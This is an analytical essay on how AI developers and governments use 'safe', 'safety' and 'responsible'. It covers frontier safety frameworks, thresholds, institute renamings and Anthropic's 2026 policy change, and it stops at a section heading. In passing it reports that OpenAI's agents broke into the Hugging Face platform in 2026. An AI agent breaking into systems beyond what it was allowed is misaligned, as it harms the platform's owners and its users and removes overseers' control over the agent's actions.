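The policy's central term, "catastrophic risk", is much looser. Anthropic uses it in its "plain meaning", declines to adopt any statute's definition, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A nerve agent attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet California's definition, but it might not meet Anthropic's. Nixon also preferred plain words to "lawyers' terms", but Anthropic accepts that the legal definition binds it and deals with it in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover legal requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

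Some of Anthropic's commitments use "safety" without defining it. The company may black out parts of its published risk reports to protect "public safety", a ground that California and New York law also allow. It also promises to notify its board promptly when a staff member's report of a breach proves correct and involves "a material safety risk", but it doesn't specify which risks qualify. "Responsible" appears mostly in names, including that of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

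OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High threshold in one of these, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, it needs them during development too. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

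OpenAI used to track a fourth capability, persuasion, but dropped it in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google's framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm if Google took no precautions. Five months after OpenAI's change, the third version of that framework added a level for harmful manipulation. Being very good at swaying voters could therefore put a model over a threshold in Google's framework, but not in OpenAI's. Both companies present these documents as their approach to safety.

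Before Google releases a model that has reached one of its levels, an internal governance body must find the "safety case" adequate, meaning the argument that the developers have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. As in the EU's AI Act, the rule depends on what somebody judges acceptable.

Microsoft's standard is older and covers ordinary products as well as the most powerful models. Its seventeen goals come close to a working definition of "responsible", since a team that meets them has done what Microsoft asks. One goal requires teams to work out the conditions in which a system should perform "reliably and safely". This resembles NIST's "under defined conditions" and has the same weakness for general-purpose chatbots.

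### Replacing the words

If a document defines a word indirectly, through thresholds and rules, a reader should be able to replace the word with those rules without changing the commitment in the sentence.

OpenAI's framework opens with a commitment to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". With the framework's own terms in place of "safely", the sentence would read roughly like this:

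> We are committed to developing highly capable AI systems. If a system reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, we will deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The new version is a much weaker promise. It no longer applies "safely" to "developing", because the main rule requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. It also leaves out most of what the public would call unsafe, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide. And "sufficiently" makes it clear that somebody has to decide how much is enough, which "safely" obscured.

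OpenAI could fairly object that the opening sentence describes all of its safety work, of which the framework is one part. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the company making this point when it dropped persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said that the framework sits within a "wider safety stack" and that persuasion does not meet its criteria, an argument Mowshowitz found unconvincing. But if so, the framework defines only how OpenAI handles three dangers, and it leaves undefined the broader word "safely", which the introduction uses to describe that handling.

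The passage from Anthropic's policy is more of an argument for why the company, since February 2026, has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong mitigations, the world could end up "less safe". In its view, the least careful companies would then determine how fast everybody moved, and "responsible developers" would no longer be able to study safety or benefit the public.

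The sentence still makes sense if "less safe" is replaced with "at higher catastrophic risk", and the change makes it clearer that the sentence is a prediction. A developer that pauses stops adding to the risk itself, so the total rises only if losing that developer's influence adds more risk than the pause prevents. This may well be true, but Anthropic doesn't estimate either amount in the policy.

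"Responsible developers" is harder to paraphrase. It could mean "developers that follow the industry-wide recommendations", but Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so the company could fall outside the group in exactly the situation that the passage describes. It could also mean "developers that carry out Anthropic's company plan", but that would make Anthropic responsible by definition. The best reading is "developers with strong mitigations", since the passage mentions strong mitigations. This makes the sentence plausible but leaves a gap in the argument, because a company can have strong mitigations and still make matters worse by speeding up the race. The reader needs a reason to want such companies at the front, and the word "responsible" implies one without stating it, because hardly anyone wants responsible people to lose influence. This is an example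 of what the University of Texas page describes as securing a case without making it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better conduct, because they will copy whatever attracts staff and customers. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic "because of X", where X is some "responsible or positive practice". One could test this argument by checking which practices spread, but the word "responsible" does not help with that, because he leaves its content blank. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it possible "to build AI safely", but does not say there how safe would be safe enough. The laws he proposes in the same essay are more specific, and include outside audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits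 on AI that improves itself.

### Thresholds as a definition of "safe enough"

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody can define "safe" in one sentence for a machine as complicated as an airliner either. Regulators draw up a long list of requirements, and an aircraft that meets them is safe enough to fly. A safety framework does the same for AI by naming the dangers, setting the point at which each becomes serious, and describing the protections that must then be in place. On this view, asking for a dictionary definition as well is a misunderstanding.

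In *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards before release, which cost money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

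Anthropic made a similar admission on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, when it said it had met its threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expects from future models. Some investors will have read the news as a good sign about the pace of research, so telling them that the company had crossed a threshold meant to mark danger may have been less brave than it seems.

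Unlike aircraft makers, who do not write the airworthiness rules, AI companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

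Anthropic has often revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May, with reasons for each change, and a ninth followed in July. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its "ASL-3" security standard had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the danger in question came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a theft by one employee was less likely to cause. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was free to loosen its own standard and did so just before first applying it.

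The research threshold is a better example for the developers. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold would not count as met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed level. Despite this restriction, Anthropic announced four months later that it had crossed the threshold.

An exact threshold also lets outsiders check a company's calculations in a way that the word "responsible" does not. Zinner describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had stated publicly that signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR could not publish everything it relied on, because Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence, including forecasts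 for future models.

The frameworks define when a model becomes dangerous far more exactly than when it is safe enough to release despite that danger. Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required for each "AI Safety Level", and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate ones in place in time. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. Instead, it describes what a developer would have to argue, and usually recommends "a strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This standard is harder to check than a list of controls, because two people may never agree on whether an argument is strong.

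OpenAI's wording has the same gap. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risks. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure was more sensible than the old one but complained that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

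*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study of 75 safety documents from three AI companies, found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments while leaving it unclear who is accountable. It also objects that the firms driving the spread of AI define its limits. The paper's own idea of safety covers inclusion and equitable access, so almost any company's definition would look narrow by comparison, but the objection about who sets the limits does not depend on that. Sympathetic and hostile readers can often agree that a model has crossed a threshold, yet disagree completely about whether the safeguards are good enough. The companies' documents do not define "safe" for that second judgment, so the developer decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

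### The dispute over "responsible scaling"

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR, then called ARC Evals, began urging other developers to write their own. "Scaling" means building more capable models by using more computing power and data. METR said a responsible scaling policy should state which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. So "responsible" had a fairly definite meaning at first: a developer was prepared to stop if continuing became too dangerous.

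Critics attacked the name within weeks. Siméon Campos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, published a post called "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". He argued that companies in other dangerous industries first set a limit on how likely a disaster of a given size may be, and then show that they are below it. Anthropic had not done this, so he thought the name overstated what the policy achieved. He suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. Campaigners for a pause in AI development objected that the phrase implied companies would keep scaling and that only how they did so was open to discussion.

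Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in "RSPs are pauses done right". He argued that a demand to pause AI leaves open when the pause should end, whereas a scaling policy states what would make a developer stop and what would let it start again. Paul Christiano, who had founded the research centre where METR began, defended the policies more cautiously. He thought they would reduce risk and make good regulation more likely, but conceded that a world united around avoiding catastrophe could do better with a long, well-enforced global pause. So one of the idea's main supporters thought scaling was the responsible course for a company in the world as it is, but not what a responsible world would choose. The name "responsible scaling policy" does not distinguish between the two.

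Hubinger's defence is weaker now because it relied on Anthropic's promise to stop. Since February 2026, the company's promise to delay has applied only in certain conditions, such as when it has a significant lead or when its competitors also have strong protections. Anthropic can still pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so. It has kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" throughout.

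Few others adopted the name "responsible scaling policy". The British government wrote of "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", a name close to the one Campos had proposed. METR now writes about "frontier AI safety policies". Both terms replace "responsible" with "safety", another word that most people approve of. California's legislators, who were writing an enforceable law, called the document a "frontier AI framework".

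## How have the words' meanings shifted over time and between countries?

Engineers had a working definition of "safe" long before anyone applied the word to chatbots. In safety engineering, which is used for reactors, railways and aircraft, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. No railway is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable for each system and setting.

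That decision is a value judgement, but engineers express it in numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk he thought people accepted in everyday life. Engineers also grade equipment. A protective device at "safety integrity level" 1, the lowest, may fail up to one time in ten in an emergency, and one at level 4 no more than one time in 10,000. Two inspectors who disagreed about nuclear power could still agree about whether a valve met level 4. Used this way, "safe" would fail the first test for an ideograph.

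### A wider word

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the engineers' definition of "safety" and argue that the word now means more than that in AI. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harms tend to widen in meaning. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later came to cover new kinds of cases, such as adults in offices and abuse online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep, and milder cases, such as single or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep.

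Fearnley and Habli find two main horizontal additions to the meaning of AI safety. The first is systemic injustice. An official description of Britain's AI Safety Institute listed "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" as relevant to safety, and a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit included disruption to labour markets. The second is existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how this idea moved from a niche debate into official speech. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a campaign group's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament.

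Over time, "safe" has come to cover more kinds of harm to health. Safety engineers worried about death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma, whereas AI researchers now also test for effects on mood and emotional dependence. Two pieces of evidence for this change are weaker than they look. Fearnley and Habli cite an experiment in which the mental state of more than 34 per cent of chatbot users got worse, but the users were simulated. They also quote a ban on manipulation from a draft of the EU's AI Act, which mentioned "physical or psychological harm". The final Act requires "significant harm", which is a higher threshold.

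In their view, the wider meaning encourages developers to look at how different harms interact, and it obliges anyone who argues that a system is safe to specify which harms they mean, and safe for whom. But it has also caused disputes. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. Some researchers avoid the label "safety" because they don't want to be associated with the movements that promote work on existential risk. A loose concept also makes it easier for a company to present a model's better general abilities as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

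Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the change is an improvement. They warn that "safety" could become too broad to guide anyone's work, but also that the old definition may miss real harms. They ask researchers to state their own definitions explicitly.

As they partly acknowledge, their method doesn't strictly track how meanings changed over time, because it mostly compares engineers with AI researchers and officials. Railway engineers still use the old definition. Many of the people who called their work "AI safety" in the 2010s were concerned with catastrophe from the start, so for them bias was the concern added later. The quotations show that the wider meanings exist, but not how common each was in a given year.

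### A weaker standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI developers have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and discarded the standards behind it. They call this "safety revisionism". Their main concern is military AI.

The argument starts from Starr's view that, in a democracy, engineers calculate the risks and society decides through its institutions which ones to accept. No legislature has made that decision for AI, so developers have set their own limits, which they justify by citing a race with China and speculative existential dangers. They describe these limits in terms that defence officials already trust.

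A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. It shows that the system meets a target already set, but Khlaaf and Myers West found that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set the target. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. An official who sees these terms may assume that a product has passed tests that it was never given. Khlaaf and Myers West call "responsible" and "trustworthy" frameworks "hollow" because the frameworks don't define how safe is safe enough.

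They make a good case that the terms have changed, but they don't identify a weapon or system that an official approved because of the confusion. Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, which they discuss at length, may well show that armies field unreliable systems, but not that the word "safety" helped bring this about. They were also writing in April 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when it was easier to dismiss dangerous AI capabilities as speculation.

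### Where the two accounts conflict

The two papers often describe different changes, and both can be right. If a city used AI to dispatch ambulances, Fearnley and Habli's wider concept of safety would also cover whether poorer districts wait longer. Khlaaf and Myers West would ask whether anyone had set a limit on how often the system may send an ambulance to the wrong street. A developer could add the first question and never answer the second, so "safety" would cover more harms but require less proof.

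They disagree about the cause. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to the technology, which can do harm in ways that a signal box cannot, although they accept that politics plays a part. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute it to the interests of companies that want to sell AI to armies and governments.

Fearnley and Habli also disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about safety cases. Fearnley and Habli welcome attempts to extend them to existential risk, and cite a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the same paper as an example of claims that nobody can verify, since "catastrophe" has no number attached. They make a similar complaint about a framework that Habli helped to write. The developers' own rules support Khlaaf and Myers West, since promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk or make "a strong argument" about it set no numerical limit, such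 as one failure in 10,000.

### Governments drop the word

Governments were adding "safety" to the names of new bodies and events until late 2024. They then began to remove it.

| Body or event | Name with "safety" | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| International summits | AI Safety Summit (Bletchley Park, November 2023) | AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), AI Action Summit (Paris, February 2025), AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, February 2026) |
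| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by November 2026) |
| Network of institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

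The summits' names are a poor guide to what happened there. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, at the first summit without "safety" in its title. None of the four summits created a legal duty.

In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, openly rejected the word "safety". He said that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, which would depend on building things such as "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering. They take the remark as a sign of how far "safety" has drifted from its original meaning, since Vance could mock the word while praising what safety engineering produces.

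Three days after that speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute. Fortune (2025) wrote that he "struck a very similar note" to Vance. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but also announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities that the staff "have always focused on". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier description of the institute, which listed discrimination. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned".

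But Kyle was partly right about continuity. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department dealt with bias and insisted that the institute could not ignore risks "from the models themselves". The institute therefore gave up injustice but kept much of loss of control, the two additions that Fearnley and Habli describe. The AI Now Institute thought the more important change was closer work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

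The American change came in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The renamed centre would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Commentators disagreed about how much the announcement changed. Carvao (2025), of Harvard, called it a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

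The list of tasks supports both of them, since the testing continued and the lobbying abroad was a new emphasis. More worrying reports came over a year later. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that officials had finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. Secrecy and weaker independence matter more to the public than a name does, and these reports don't link either to the loss of the word "safety". Both headlines about the staff still call the body a "center for AI safety".

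The international network changed least. Its *Mission statement* (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The network was later renamed, which the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members still meet and publish joint guidance on testing, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* shows.

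### "Responsible" as a replacement

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, used Vance's speech to argue for talking about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), he objected that talk of "AI safety" obscures the fact that AI "isn't inherently unsafe".

Safety engineers would accept part of this. They also think that safety depends on how and where people use a system, and Khlaaf and Myers West deny that anyone can assess a model's "general" safety. But this is a reason to specify the use, which "responsible" doesn't do either. "Responsible" also describes the developers rather than the product. A careful developer can still release a dangerous product, and a buyer needs to know about the danger. Engineers have a tradition of defining "safe" with numbers but have none for "responsible", so Ng would replace "safe"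 with a word that is harder to define.

Governments that were moving away from "safety" also found "responsible" useful. Kyle used it to justify dropping "safety" when he called the renaming "the logical next step in how we approach responsible AI development" and said it would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The Pentagon has since redefined "responsible AI" for its own purposes.

### Did OpenAI delete "safely" from its mission?

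American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax form. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's form for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely". Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every previous filing and that the company had removed all safety language from its mission statement.

OpenAI dropped "safe", "safely" and "responsibly" from its mission statement in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, signed in November 2025. The mission is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording in every filing from 2016. The early statements mentioned "safe AI technology", the one for 2021 added a promise to "responsibly deploy" it, and "safely" appeared only in the filings for 2022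 and 2023. The new wording is almost the same as the description of the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

OpenAI also still uses "safely" in its list of achievements. It explains there that it set up a safety committee because of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity", which repeats the old mission statement nearly word for word.

Ebrahim thinks the deletion of "safely" shows that profit now comes before safety, but the word had no definition and committed OpenAI to very little. Another deletion in the filing supports him better. The old statement described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a fairly definite claim that would have been awkward for a company seeking investors.

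Meanwhile, some safety duties became more specific. Ebrahim describes an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, under which a safety committee has authority that could include halting a release. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not financial interests. Ebrahim objects that it will be hard to hold directors to account for safety when the mission doesn't mention it, and that all but one of them sit on both boards. The criticism is fair, because a duty to consider only the mission is weaker if the mission leaves safety out.

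### One word in Chinese, two in English

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese titles of both the Food Safety Law and the Data Security Law, and translators choose the English word to suit the subject. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is nearly lost in Chinese translation, because both names are usually translated the same way. To show the difference, a translator has to add the English names or use a rarer word.

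The choice is harder in texts on AI, where both senses often apply. In September 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a document officially titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English. The first principle in the English version calls for equal emphasis on development and "security". The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both the title and the principle, so the translators introduced a distinction that the original does not make.

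The same committee's 2024 requirements for generative AI services list 31 *anquan* risks, and the first group includes content that incites people to subvert state power. Some English versions call these "safety" requirements and others "security" requirements. A British reader who sees "safety" may expect only rules about dangerous advice, but the requirements also cover political censorship. Kyle, by contrast, told Parliament that his institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech.

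This difference comes from which uses of a word a state enforces and a community gets used to, as with "liberty" in Texas and Poland. Dictionary definitions don't explain it, since German *Sicherheit* also covers both safety and security, yet German law doesn't treat calls for a change of political system as a defect in a chatbot. China and Western governments all signed the declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, and could do so sincerely while having quite different dangers in mind.

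### Drift or stretching?

By the test of movement, the extension of "safe" to emotional harm looks like drift, because it followed new evidence rather than the speakers' needs. Few earlier products could act as a lonely teenager's confidant, and developers had little to gain from treating the results as a safety problem. OpenAI faces lawsuits that allege psychological manipulation and wrongful death. The extension to existential risk is more mixed. More capable models made the worry more credible, but the worry also suited companies that wanted attention on future dangers.

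Politicians also had reasons to widen the meaning of "safety". In November 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, calls this smart politics because it brought together campaigners on existential risk and campaigners on present harms. He feared that it would also reduce arguments about corporate power to arguments about audits and reporting. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes how technologies presented as improving safety can help companies avoid existing rules or shape future ones. This gives companies a motive to stretch the word but doesn't show that they did. The looser use of "safety case" is better evidence, because developers kept an engineering term and relaxed what it required.

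The retreat of 2025 cannot be drift of this kind, because nobody discovered between November 2024 and June 2025 that AI had become less dangerous. Kyle reported in his letter "a clear upward trend" in the capabilities most relevant to national security, which is a good reason to do more work on security but not to do less on bias. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 explains the timing better. But the word was dropped rather than stretched to cover something new, and much of the testing continued without it.

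Vance and Lutnick could reject "AI safety" because it had become the name of a field, with its own institutes, researchers and opponents, but neither argued that AI should be unsafe. When Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name, he still said that the main job of any government was "ensuring its citizens are safe and protected".

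## Have the words been used to justify contested decisions?

Nixon gave "confidentiality" as his reason for refusing to hand over his tapes, which raised the questions of whether the word covered the refusal and whether the public believed him. The same questions apply to three events of 2026: Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, the US defence department redefined "responsible AI", and Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold in its safety policy. In each case, people might have acted and reacted in the same way if nobody had used the word.

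### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

According to GovAI, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. This requirement was less absolute than Semafor's term for it, "binary trigger", suggests. The board could amend the policy, and from October 2024 the text allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. On 24 February 2026 the company withdrew the general promise to pause but kept the policy's name.

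Anthropic explained that part of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, other companies and governments would see the danger and act, but the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". For example, its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the test results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

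The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and doubted that any single developer could meet the policy's later requirements. RAND, an American research institute, had described protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Semafor quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

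The new policy includes a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". It also includes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, so it could have kept the promise and defined those levels in a way that made compliance easy. A company that wanted to exploit a vague word would probably have done that, but Anthropic wrote that doing so would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

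Critics objected at once. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic's policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected chatbots' ordinary errors, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, described a "vicious cycle" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly.

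### What "safe" has to mean for each side

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories complain that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They also accuse it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length.

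The statement does not define "safe", and its signatories could hardly have agreed on a definition. They include Holly Elmore, who runs a campaign to pause AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". But the signatories' argument works only if "safe" describes a company's own conduct, so that a safe company does not run towards a disaster it has predicted, whatever its rivals do.

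Anthropic needs "responsible" to have a comparative meaning. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry by showing how to build the technology "responsibly", but only if the company is at the frontier. This argument depends on whether the world is in less danger with Anthropic in the race than without it.

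Both sides could be right. Suppose four lorries loaded with explosives are racing through a town, and a fifth joins them. Its driver is more careful than the others and hopes they will copy her. If they do, she may make an explosion less likely. A resident could still say that nobody who races explosives through a town is a safe driver, and evidence that the other four had slowed down would not prove the resident wrong.

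There is some evidence relevant to Anthropic's claim. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. But an additional company developing AI may also make the others move faster, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who signed the statement, says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than others. He is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to "*change the circumstances*". He therefore keeps the word "responsibility" and uses it to demand more. Amodei did something similar when an interviewer asked him in September whether he believed that AI could kill everyone. By Soares's account, Amodei replied that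 Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic, which Coxon promptly denied. The two men disagreed about who was failing to act responsibly, but neither questioned responsibility as the standard.

### Did "responsible" help Anthropic?

In the February announcement, "responsible" appears only in the policy's name. Anthropic's reasons do not depend on the word, because they concern ambiguous tests, politics and the limits of what one company can do. The word matters much more in Amodei's October post. The argument there for staying at the frontier relies on "responsibly", because showing only that the technology can be built would not raise anybody's standards.

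Amodei did give the word some content, by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but limited access to a few cyber defence partners until their general release in June, when stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready. He thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Keeping a product off the market counts against calling a word an ideograph, because the speaker has stuck to a meaning despite the commercial harm. But the old promise was about stopping development, which is much harder than delaying a release.

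METR's original idea of responsible scaling included being ready to stop, but a company can now follow a "Responsible Scaling Policy" and continue in conditions where earlier versions required a pause. Anthropic had learned that its tests were inconclusive, which explains part of the change but doesn't show that the models were less dangerous. The argument about competitors "blazing ahead" concerns Anthropic's position relative to them. Anthropic seems to have stretched the meaning of "responsible", although it did so openly and before any model had forced it to decide whether to pause.

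Institutional investors still sought nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, according to a report from a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026). Anthropic charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, and that over 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

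The share sale is poor evidence that investors accepted Anthropic's idea of safety, because they may have bought shares only for profit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic did not think "safe" was its best argument to investors.

The signatories are better evidence that people share the goal, since they accuse Anthropic of falling short of "safe" rather than dismissing the word as advertising. One signatory, Thomas Metzinger, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense in 2019, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Signing did not contradict that view, because the statement calls a company unsafe rather than a machine.

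Competitive pressure is enough to explain the February decision, and Anthropic would probably have made the same decision if the policy had had a plainer name. The signatories believe that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic win over investors, employees and the public, but their statement gives no evidence that anyone joined or backed the company because of it.

### The Pentagon redefines "responsible AI"

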